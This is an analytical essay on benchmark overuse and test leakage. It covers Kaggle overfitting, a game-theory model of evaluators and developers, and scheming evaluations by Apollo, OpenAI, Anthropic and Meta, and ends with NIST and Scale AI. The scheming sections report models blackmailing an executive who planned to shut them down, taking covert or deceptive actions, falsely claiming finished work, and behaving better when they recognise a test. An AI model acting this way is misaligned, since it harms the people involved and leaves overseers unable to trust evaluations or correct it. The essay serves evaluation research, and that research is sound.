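The contests showed signs of mild overfitting. Gaps too large to be due to chance were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if teams slowly adapted to the public scores. But the gaps were too small to change the overall conclusions of the contests.

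Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason. Someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder, because small differences don't affect what they do next. Similarity between models may also have helped. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, 2019) found that models built for the image recognition test ImageNet agree more than their accuracy alone would suggest. If a hundred models make nearly the same mistakes, luck is unlikely to put one far ahead of the rest.

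The number of submissions also overstates how much each person learned. The photo contest had 200 teams and 1,830 submissions, or about nine per team.

### Why AI developers may differ

The Kaggle results are reassuring about large tests, but many tests of leading AI models are small. Roelofs and colleagues suggested a minimum of about 10,000 items. FrontierMath began with 300, and each hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120. Of the five accuracy contests with unusually large gaps, four had very small test sets or data from only a few people, and the fifth had not divided its items randomly. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably treated these as special cases, so their main finding provides little evidence about tests with a few hundred items.

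Picking the best of many scores inflates the result less when the test has more items. Suppose a developer scores 200 equally good versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of answering any item correctly. The best score will be too high by about 8 percentage points on average with 300 items, and by about 1.4 points with 10,000. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the excess would be smaller in both cases.

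Kaggle competitors and AI developers also have different incentives. A Kaggle competitor gains little by overfitting to the public leaderboard, because the prize depends on other test items. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that all contests base final scores only on examples whose results the organiser has never reported. Most AI benchmarks have no such final set, so developers try to raise the same score that customers and investors see, and that score may be worth far more than a Kaggle prize. A large company can also automate the search for higher scores and continue it for years, while most Kaggle contests end after a few months.

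Many outside evaluators test a model only around its release. A developer that gets ten scores in two years can't learn much about the test from the scores alone. The risk is greatest when the developer can run the test itself or request results whenever it likes. An evaluator can reduce this risk with little effort by limiting the number of runs and withholding results for individual items.

### A game between evaluator and developer

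A developer can also learn which kinds of tasks a test contains and neglect everything else. On Kaggle, this would not create a gap between public and final scores, because both are computed on the same kinds of items. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society. A task may be a single question or a whole benchmark. *F* is the set of these tasks, and |*F*| is their number. Each task *f* has a weight *μ*(*f*) that reflects how much it matters, and the weights add up to 1. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, the developer builds the model it expects to score highest, and then the evaluator runs the test.

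If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out part of *F*, the developer has no reason to work on the missing tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list there are possible tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. They prove this worst-case result by adding a very important task that only a different model does well on. In practice, training on one kind of task often helps with others, so a fixed list may do less harm than the theorem allows.

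Now suppose the evaluator keeps its pool secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer doesn't know what will come up, so it does best to prepare for everything it thinks the pool might contain. For example, if the evaluator has tasks only in English but the developer believes some could be in Swahili, the developer has a reason to improve the model's Swahili. The evaluator can therefore encourage work on abilities it can't test.

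The loss to society then depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that this loss is at most 4*B* times the distance between those beliefs and the true weights *μ*, where *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. The distance is the share of the total weight that would have to move to make the beliefs match the true weights.

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about pay and performance. In work that Truong and colleagues discuss elsewhere, Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied an employer who chooses at random between two ways of weighting a worker's results. The worker then has to spread effort across several goals. Choosing at random can work better than any scheme disclosed in advance if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which goals are easiest to reach.

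### What the developer learns over time

A secret pool becomes less useful as the developer sees more of its tasks. Suppose the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each round and the developer sees them. After *t* rounds it has observed *m* = *kt* tasks. The theorem's bound on society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is

loss ≤ 4*B* · *m* / (*m* + |*F*|).

If *F* has 1,000 tasks and 10 are revealed in each of 10 rounds, *m* is 100. The bound is 4*B* × 100/1,100, or about 0.36*B*. If scores on each task can range from 0 to 100%, society loses at most about 36 percentage points of average performance.

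The loss can never exceed *B*, because no two models differ by more than that on any task. The bound reaches *B* when *m* is a third of |*F*|, so it is uninformative after about 333 of the 1,000 tasks. A slightly more careful version of the same proof reduces the factor of 4 to 2, which lowers the bound in the example to 0.18*B* and keeps it informative until *m* equals |*F*|.

A more serious problem is that the theorem and its proof use different starting beliefs. In the theorem, the developer's initial belief matches *μ* but carries the weight of only one observation. The proof assumes a belief as firm as if the developer had already seen |*F*| tasks. In general, if the belief is worth *w* observations, the bound is 4*Bm*/(*m* + *w*). With *w* = 1, it exceeds *B* after the first revealed task, and with *w* = 100, it exceeds *B* well before the tenth round of the example. The theorem's formula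 is therefore valid only for a developer that is slow to change its beliefs, which may not describe an AI company that routinely studies its competitors' scores.

The actual loss may also be far below the bound, because leaks do harm to the extent that the evaluator's pool is biased. If the pool represents society's needs well, a developer that learns what is in it will still build a good model.

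### Small samples leak less but measure worse

The evaluator could slow the leak by drawing very few tasks per round, but the scores would then be noisy. If the evaluator's pool contains *N* tasks and a model's scores on them have variance *σ*², the variance of the average over *k* tasks is

(*σ*²/*k*) × (*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1).

The last factor is there because the evaluator never draws the same task twice in one round. It is close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the pool. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The table assumes that the pool contains all 1,000 tasks and that the model passes half of them.

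| Tasks per round | Standard error of each score | Bound on the loss after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.04*B* |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.36*B* |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.92*B* |
| 100 | 5 points | No useful bound |

With 10 tasks, an evaluator can barely distinguish a model that passes half the pool from one that passes three-quarters. With 100, the score is fairly precise, but the developer may see the whole pool within ten rounds if the evaluator avoids repeats. Giving every model the same tasks would remove some of the noise from comparisons, but not from individual scores.

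The trade-off depends on the model's assumption that the developer sees every task used for scoring. If the evaluator could run 100 tasks without revealing them, it would get the precision without most of the leak, because the developer would learn much less from the scores than from the tasks.

### New kinds of tasks

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator look for abilities its pool neglects and add tasks for them. It could find these gaps through, for example, user complaints or a check of which languages and skills the pool covers. In each round of their model, the evaluator replaces a fraction *ρ* of the pool's weight with tasks around a gap it has found. At *ρ* = 0.1, the bias falls to about 35% of its original size after ten rounds. Some bias remains because each correction is concentrated around one gap. The developer's knowledge also becomes outdated, because its old observations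 describe an earlier version of the pool.

Refreshing the pool with new questions of the same kinds stops a model from reciting old answers, but the developer still knows what to prepare for. If an evaluator writes new questions every month but only in English, the developer can learn that Swahili never comes up, and the evaluator has to add Swahili questions to change that.

Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation based partly on real data. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to estimate which of eight underlying skills each question requires. They then simulated a developer with a fixed amount of effort to divide among the skills. The simulation had a pool of 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew only 90 of them, which involved just four of the eight skills.

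When the evaluator published fixed tasks, the simulated developer concentrated on those four skills, regardless of how many tasks were public. Under random selection, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. The benefit shrank if the developer knew about fewer skills. In a longer simulation of 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its pool, and grew faster when it revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting the pool slowly, as many public benchmarks do.

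The simulation shows that the theory is consistent, but it is weak evidence about real companies. The MMLU-Pro data determined only which skills each question needs. Nobody trained a language model, and the simulated developer followed the behaviour that the theory assumes. The developer also had a fixed total amount of skill, so it could improve in one area only by getting worse in another. Real developers face some such trade-offs, but a larger or better-trained model often improves at many things at once. Real developers also have customers, who give them a reason to work on abilities that no benchmark covers.

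Another fragile assumption is that the developer will remain uncertain about what the pool covers. Random selection encourages broad preparation only while the developer thinks the pool may be broader than it is. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private but publishing the test's design. This would help the public judge the test, but it would also reveal much of what the pool covers and so weaken the developer's incentive to prepare for anything else.

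The paper's formula for the best sample size also needs caution. For 1,000 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a model that passes half of the tasks, the formula gives a sample of about five tasks per round. The standard error would then be about 22 percentage points, too large for a useful ranking. The sample is so small because the formula adds the variance, a squared quantity, directly to the loss, which gives noise too little weight.

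The advice to add new kinds of tasks doesn't depend on these details. If a test omits an important ability, keeping the test secret or writing fresh questions of the same kind won't fix the omission. But new kinds of tasks take a lot of work to add. HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers published hundreds every year. Changing the mix also makes scores from different years harder to compare. An evaluator can limit this problem by keeping some of the old kinds of tasks in every round, with fresh questions, and reporting their results separately.

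## Scheming tests: when the developer trains against what is being tested

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI measure what a model can do. Other tests measure how it behaves when it could gain from misbehaving, for example whether it hides a mistake that its user would never notice. When such a test reveals a fault, the developer should train the model to correct it, which is much easier if the developer has the failing examples. Training on a test of behaviour is therefore not obviously cheating, because it may be how the developer fixes the fault.

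Training a model on a test for deception can do a kind of harm that training on a mathematics test does not. After a developer trains on leaked mathematics problems, an evaluator can still measure the model's real ability with new ones. A model trained on a test for deception may become more honest, or it may only learn to recognise such tests and behave well during them. The measured rate of deception falls in both cases, and new items in the same style may not reveal the difference, because the model may recognise those too.

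This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can also distort tests of ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might hold back on a test of dangerous skills to avoid restrictions, and might appear more honest on a test of behaviour than it would be in use. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

A small calculation shows how far awareness can mislead. Suppose a model deceives in a share *d* of the runs it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in a share *q* of runs. The measured rate is then

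(1 − *q*) · *d*.

With *d* at 10% and *q* at 50%, the evaluator measures a deception rate of 5%. If training raises *q* to 90% and leaves *d* unchanged, the evaluator measures 1% and reports a fivefold improvement. In real use, where few requests look like tests, the model would deceive as often as before.

### The Apollo and OpenAI study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, made the main attempt to train this behaviour away and check the result. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned (to have the goals its developers intend) while secretly pursuing something else. The study measured something simpler, *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's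 head said they used covert actions as a stand-in because current models could not yet scheme in the full sense. The scenarios were short, perhaps five to ten steps.

The researchers took the versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI was already selling and trained both models to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations. If the model can't comply, it must refuse and alert someone.

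They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were not used in training. Different researchers had built these evaluations independently, using other methods and to test other uses of the models.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is a much better holdout than a random selection of the training scenarios. But the researchers withheld the tests only from the models, not from the developer. Apollo led the evaluations and also built training environments, OpenAI did most of the training, and both teams had both sets of data. Nothing prevented them from using the 26 tests for validation, for example by keeping whichever version of the training did best on them. There is no sign that this happened, and OpenAI drew attention to the main reasons for doubting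 the result. An outside evaluator certifying a finished model would need to separate the tests from the developer more strictly.

OpenAI also ran an internal test made of conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, in which a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. Training roughly halved the deception rate on this test, from 31.4% to 14.2%, rather than reducing it thirtyfold. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly, because the methods differ, and says it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. It suggests that the models may have recognised the scheming tests, or that false claims about finished work may be a different fault, which rules against scheming address less well.

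### Separating honesty from recognition

To find out how much awareness of being tested mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. In some runs they removed a model's remarks that the situation looked like a test, and in others they inserted such remarks. The models took covert actions more often without the remarks and less often with them. Awareness therefore affects behaviour, and some of the measured improvement may have come from it.

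Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. By the formula above, if o3 had remained as deceptive as before whenever it believed a scenario was real, it would have had to suspect a test in at least 97% of runs after the training for covert actions to fall to 0.4%. This is possible if models often recognise tests without writing it down, but they would have to do so almost every time across 26 differently built evaluations. The training probably made the models more honest, though by less than a factor of thirty.

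The edits affect only the suspicions that a model writes down. They also require access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides. Apollo received limited access to it during the project.

As a precaution, the researchers left out any training example in which the model mentioned a test, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another talk by Apollo's head. The model's awareness of being tested still rose during a fairly short training run, and some of the alignment training at least doubled it. Awareness also rose in training that had nothing to do with scheming, going from 2% to 20.6% in one large run meant to improve a model's abilities. An evaluator therefore can't prevent awareness just by keeping its tests out of training.

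Apollo and OpenAI have continued this work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests and that researchers should study it in current models while they still can.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced the same problem with a model it was about to release. Its agentic misalignment suite makes a model an assistant at a fictional company, where it can read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. Earlier Claude models and several competitors' models often blackmailed him. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the new model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 runs of an expanded suite.

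The model was also much more likely than its predecessors to mention that it might be in a test. In Anthropic's automated audit, where another AI model plays the user and looks for bad behaviour, it said this or refused because of it in about 13% of conversations. Two outside evaluators found the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute counted unprompted remarks about a test in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references in 58%, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception in its main tests, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models, but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was part of the reason.

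The British institute also asked the models directly whether a given situation was a test or real use, and Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. The earlier models may therefore have recognised tests about as well but mentioned it less often in their output, which would make their scores uncertain too.

To study unspoken awareness of being tested, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model associated with the idea that a situation is artificial. These patterns had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed them and reran the tests, harmful behaviour increased in some scenarios, mostly because the model became more willing to go along with harmful requests. But even with the most damaging suppression, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that awareness explains some, but not all, of the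 improvement.

This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, and it is consistent with the o3 calculation. But it depends on finding the right patterns, and a model could represent the same idea in a way the researchers missed. The experiment also requires access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has.

Anthropic had other reasons for confidence. Staff used early versions of the model for ordinary programming, and an automatic monitor that checked about a tenth of its actions found no increase in worrying behaviour. Many of the less dramatic test scenarios never provoked suspicion. However, opportunities for blackmail rarely arise in everyday programming, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of how the model would behave in the situations the suite was built to test.

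### Why Anthropic withheld the Haiku 4.5 results

Anthropic decided not to publish full results from the suite for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* explains that the tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 gave many clear signs of recognising all three. Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised them when it said nothing, and did not trust the results as evidence of what it would do in a real emergency. In the broader automated audit, 9% of conversations contained clear signs that the model was aware of being tested.

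Anthropic did say that the model behaved almost perfectly, with a handful of edge cases. It reasoned that a good result on the suite offers little reassurance, while a bad one would still be worrying. This is a sensible way to treat a test that the model recognises, because a model has a serious problem if it blackmails someone even when it suspects it is being tested. Publishing the exact figures with this warning would have been more useful to outside researchers, though people tend to repeat a rate near zero without the warning.

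### Training on the scenarios themselves

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic guessed that the awareness was related to training the model on more behaviours resembling those under test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later described that training. Anthropic had generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the suite, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on them.

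Kutasov and colleagues then studied the effects of this kind of training. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training predates the publication of the blackmail scenario and so could not have included descriptions of the test. They trained copies of the model on different material and tested how often each copy would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training material | Amount (tokens, or pieces of words) | Harmful behaviour |
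|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored the same on the blackmail suite but differed in a separate automated audit. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit. The model trained on advice did best, even though in its training conversations the user had the dilemma and the assistant only had to discuss it. A developer that looked only at the blackmail suite would have judged the two methods equal.

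Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on such scenarios risky because it hides the fault from the test without removing much of it. They report that Sonnet 4.5, which has a near-zero rate of blackmail, misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Anthropic changed many other things between the two models.

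The experiment also supports the developer's side of the argument. By studying the failures, the researchers worked out a likely cause. Nearly all the earlier safety training had consisted of chats, while the suite gives the model tools and a job to do. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the assistant in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggested that it was continuing a story about an AI instead of acting as itself. The researchers couldn't have learned either of these things from a failure rate alone, and both pointed to a remedy that didn't involve the test scenarios.

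But Anthropic still used the suite for validation, because the researchers tried many sets of training material and kept those that lowered the score on it. The result is convincing because of the separate audit.

Researchers don't yet know whether such indirect training works in general. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar method. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs changed a model's behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents, but the difference disappeared in less similar ones. In tests where the model carried out tasks, the extra training made no measurable difference. The two companies used different models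 and documents, so both results may be right.

Avoiding the test scenarios in training does not prevent awareness either. Opus 4.5 never trained on them, yet its spoken awareness rose during training to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's model card as quoted in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic's original guess can therefore be only part of the explanation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and could largely tell them from real use internally, though the effects on its behaviour had been modest so far. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, cited in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave strong awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

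### Muse Spark on public and internal tests

Meta's Muse Spark allows a comparison between tests a model could have read about and tests it could not. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised Apollo's tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta then ran its own tests, using an automatic classifier to look for any hint of suspicion in the model's reasoning.

The summary of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives a suspicion rate of 19.8% on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones. A later section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, and only these lower figures fit the results for individual tests.

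| Test | What it presents | Availability | Runs with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Pressure to lie | Public | 35.8% |
| DeceptionBench, longer conversations | Pressure to lie | Public | 35.6% |
| ImpossibleBench | Coding tasks that reward cheating | Public | 12.0% |
| AbstentionBench | Questions without enough information | Public | 8.5% |
| CharXiv, missing images | Questions about absent pictures | Public | 7.0% |
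| IHEval | Conflicting instructions | Public | 6.8% |
| Underspecified intent | Vague requests | Internal | 2.2% |
| Underlying user intent | Requests at odds with the user's real aim | Internal | 0.4% |
| Sycophancy | Openings for flattery | Internal | 0.2% |

The average for public tests gives each test equal weight, so the two versions of DeceptionBench account for much of it. Weighting every run equally gives suspicion rates of about 10% on public tests and 1.2% on internal ones. The gap is still large, and no single test accounts for it.

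Meta's two explanations are that the model may have read about the public tests during training and that the internal scenarios may look more realistic. The tests' different subjects may also matter, because a prompt that urges an assistant to lie looks like a test to almost anyone, while vague requests are common in ordinary use. Differences in subject would also explain why suspicion varies fivefold among the public tests, which publication alone does not.

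Apollo's experience also suggests that keeping a test private doesn't prevent models from recognising it, because Apollo found record levels of test awareness on its own internal tests. But Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning, so it had evidently learned something about the organisation's work from public sources. Meta could distinguish between these explanations by writing a private version of DeceptionBench in the same way as the original. If the model grew suspicious in about a third of those runs too, the cause would be the test's style rather than its publication.

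Suspicion had a limited effect on the results. Meta found a statistically significant difference between suspicious and unsuspicious runs in only three of 20 evaluations. On AbstentionBench, the model correctly declined to answer in 82% of suspicious runs and 57% of the others. As only 8.5% of runs were suspicious, this would have raised the overall score by about 2 points. Even that may overstate the effect, because an obvious trick question is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to handle correctly. On DeceptionBench, where suspicion was most common, the deception rate was about 1% with suspicion and 2% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

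All of this concerns suspicion that a model puts in writing. Meta acknowledges that a model can act on awareness of being tested without expressing it, and Meta's comparison would miss those cases.

Muse Spark also shows that a public test can still expose a fault. On the published version of Anthropic's blackmail suite, it took a harmful action in 47.7% of 234 runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Muse Spark's failures are informative however much it had read about the suite, but the other two models' lack of harmful actions is harder to interpret. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.6 on similar scenarios, which makes its result easier to interpret, but Apollo's difficulty in assessing that model remains.

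### What developers disclose about their training

A low rate of deception is much easier to interpret if readers know whether the training data included anything like the test. Developers have disclosed this in a few places. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic marks one of the test sets in its internal study as very similar to scenarios used in training. Kutasov and colleagues identify the models that were trained on such scenarios. In its Muse Spark report, Meta states that it did not directly train the model to resist the prompts that evaluators used to make it underperform on purpose. Meta's statement covers one kind of test but not the public benchmarks.

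Outsiders have to take such statements on trust. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that third parties should examine the training itself, including intermediate versions of the model, the training environments, the reward signals and the datasets. It argued that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. An inspector with this access could find out whether the training included test-like scenarios, but would still need a test the model had not learned to recognise to find out how the training had affected it.

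### Shared and withheld families

An evaluator can give the developer failing examples and still test whether the fix worked if it shares some scenarios and withholds others. Each family of scenarios has to be shared or withheld as a whole. A family contains every scenario with the same core, such as an assistant that faces shutdown and finds a way to blackmail the person responsible. Changing the names, the company or the wording produces thousands of variants in the same family.

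If an evaluator shares half of these variants and withholds the rest, a model that has learned to recognise the core will behave well on both halves. The withheld half would catch a model that had memorised only the exact wording.

The number of variants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Statisticians correct for this kind of repetition by estimating how many independent observations the data are worth. With *N* runs spread evenly over families of *m* variants each, the number is

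*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between results within a family. It is 0 if variants behave like unrelated scenarios and 1 if they all come out the same way. Three families with 1,000 variants each give 3,000 runs. If *r* is 0.5, these are worth about six independent scenarios.

Suppose an evaluator draws three families at random from all the kinds of situation it cares about, and the model behaves perfectly in each. At 95% confidence, the model could still misbehave in up to 63% of those kinds of situation. Testing more variants of the same three families would not lower that limit, but testing 26 families, the number of evaluations in the Apollo and OpenAI study, would lower it to about 11% if the model behaved perfectly in all of them.

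In practice, the division could work like this:

1. The evaluator gives the developer the shared families in full, with transcripts of the failures. The developer may train on them, and nobody treats later scores on them as evidence of safety.
2. The evaluator keeps the other families from the developer's researchers and does not publish them. They should involve different temptations and settings, and preferably come from different authors.
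3. After the repair, the evaluator compares the two groups. If misbehaviour falls only in the shared families, the repair was narrow, as with Anthropic's training on similar scenarios.
4. If it falls in both, the evaluator checks whether awareness rose in the withheld families, for example by reading the model's reasoning.

The last step matters because even a true holdout test can't show why a model behaved well. Different researchers produced the Apollo and OpenAI tests and the training data, but the models' awareness of being tested still made the results harder to interpret.

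The hardest case is when a withheld family of tests exposes dangerous behavior, and the developer has a fair claim to see the tests. The evaluator can first describe the problem in general terms, such as a tendency to conceal errors when reporting them would delay a project. If the developer can't fix the problem from that description, the evaluator should hand over the whole family and write a new one, preferably with a different core.

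## NIST and Scale AI: outside bodies that keep the test

A withheld test is safest if the evaluator never has to send it to the developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, tests face recognition software this way. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. NIST uses the term *sequestered data* for data that researchers and developers have not seen before.

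Scale AI, a company that sells training data, also ranks AI models with private questions. But it has to send the questions to developers' servers, and some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

### How NIST tests face recognition

In 2023, NIST split its long-running Face Recognition Vendor Test into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that identifies people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyses pictures in other ways, such as estimating someone's age. FRTE has two main tests. In the 1:1 test, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as a passport gate does. In the 1:N test, it searches for one face in a large collection.

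The programme is large. Developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the 1:1 test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people for the search test.

A typical test works as follows:

1. NIST publishes a test plan, the programming interface that the software must use, and a validation package for checking that the software runs.
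2. The developer signs an agreement and sends its software to NIST in encrypted form.
3. NIST runs the software on its own hardware, with the sequestered photos.
4. NIST gives the developer its results and publishes them.

Developers therefore know the rules well. For its video test, described in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST published a draft plan for public comment. It later sent developers report cards on their first attempt and let them submit again.

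NIST needs so much data because good face recognition software rarely makes mistakes. In the 1:1 test, NIST usually sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, then counts how often it fails to match two photos of the same person. Iris ID's first algorithm failed on 1.08% of such pairs of border photos. To measure a false match rate of one in a million to within about 10%, NIST needs about 100 false matches, which takes about 100 million comparisons. About 14,000 portraits of different people give that many pairs, although pairs that share a photo are not independent.

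The amount of data also limits how much a developer can gain from repeated scoring. A developer may submit to each main test once every four months, or 27 times in nine years. If it submitted 27 equally good algorithms that each fail on 1% of genuine pairs, and NIST tested each on a million pairs, the luckiest would score only about 0.02 percentage points better than the rest. NIST also publishes every score, whereas developers on Chatbot Arena can withhold the results of private trials.

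Because the photos stay with NIST, it can also reuse them for years, more safely than ARC Prize can reuse its semi-private questions. NIST repeated a 2014 study of age estimation with the same 6.2 million visa photos (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*), and most of the new algorithms beat the best one from 2014.

Secret photos can contain errors, as FrontierMath's secret problems did. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) notes that NIST's police photos include some people under two identities, so software that correctly matches the two appears to have made a mistake. NIST has also wrongly included images in its test sets, then disclosed and corrected the errors (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, NIST, 2021). Because NIST keeps the developers' software, it can rerun an old test after a correction. An evaluator that reaches models through the internet can't do this once a developer has retired a model.

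### Why developers accept NIST's terms

Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers cannot take part anonymously, and NIST publishes all results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software. NIST kept its participation procedures when it renamed the programme.

In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and not to pass it on without permission. NIST may use the software only to run the agreed test and to repeat it if NIST finds errors. Developers also send compiled code, which is hard for people to read. NIST (2020) therefore reports how accurate each algorithm is but not how it works.

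Testing is free, but developers take part mainly for commercial reasons. Many public and private customers treat a NIST test as "table stakes" or explicitly require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. A high rank is also good advertising. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its results in the search test as proof of its leadership in the field.

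A face recognition company that takes part in NIST's testing hands over one of its most valuable products. This suggests that developers will take that risk if their customers insist on outside testing. Customers for large language models have not generally insisted on it. These models are also much harder for an outside body to run, and their developers have more to lose if someone steals a copy.

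NIST's agreement allows developers to submit prototypes that they don't sell, so a customer may still buy something different from what NIST tested. Llama 4 had the same problem on Chatbot Arena. Grother also warns that organisations may keep using old algorithms after better ones appear. A buyer has to check that the version on offer is the one NIST tested.

### Scale AI's private leaderboards

Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, initially tested models on coding, answering in Spanish, following detailed instructions and solving school mathematics. They used about 1,000 private examples, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*. In every test except mathematics, Scale gave pairs of models 50 prompts at a time, and human graders judged which model answered better and by how much.

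The programme has since grown. Scale added 15 benchmarks in 2025 and published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models, according to *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025).

Keeping the questions unpublished stops developers from finding them on the web, but the developer of a closed model still receives them the first time Scale AI tests one of its models. Scale therefore applies a first-exposure rule, under which a model can by default appear on a leaderboard only if its developer has never received the questions before. Scale thus assumes that any questions it has sent may have leaked, as Jacovi and colleagues recommended in 2023.

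The rule is sensible but takes a lot of work to follow. Whenever a developer releases a new model, Scale has to write new questions or leave the model out. If it writes new ones, it also has to retest the older models for a fair comparison, which sends the new questions to their developers too.

Scale therefore makes exceptions for some major launches if it thinks the risk is low. It shows these models in grey and warns readers that their developers may have seen the questions. The exceptions are likely to help large companies most, because their launches attract the most attention, and a small laboratory with a second model may not get one. Scale also has to judge the risk without access to the developer's training data.

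ARC Prize instead asks for zero data retention so it can reuse its questions, but it has to trust the developer to keep that promise. Scale's rule avoids this but requires a steady supply of new questions. NIST can reuse the photos without relying on a developer's promise, because they never leave its machines.

### When an evaluator sells training data

Scale has a conflict of interest because it sells training data to companies whose models it ranks. It could favour a customer by choosing questions that suit the customer's model. It could also give a customer an advantage by accident. If Scale's staff have similar ideas about what makes a good programming task, they may put similar tasks into the training data and the test. The customer's model would then have been trained on tasks like those in the test, even though nobody had leaked a question.

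Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini made the main case against such evaluators in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an article on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR. They argue that customers may spend heavily in the hope of a good ranking, which puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. They suggest that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and separate the staff who test models from those who sell data, as financial firms do.

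The best reply to the argument about money is that Scale has many customers who compete with each other. If it favoured one, it would risk losing the others, and a leaderboard that people distrust has little commercial value. This reply is fair when the choice is between two customers, but weaker when a developer buys nothing from Scale, because ranking that developer too low would not lose Scale a customer.

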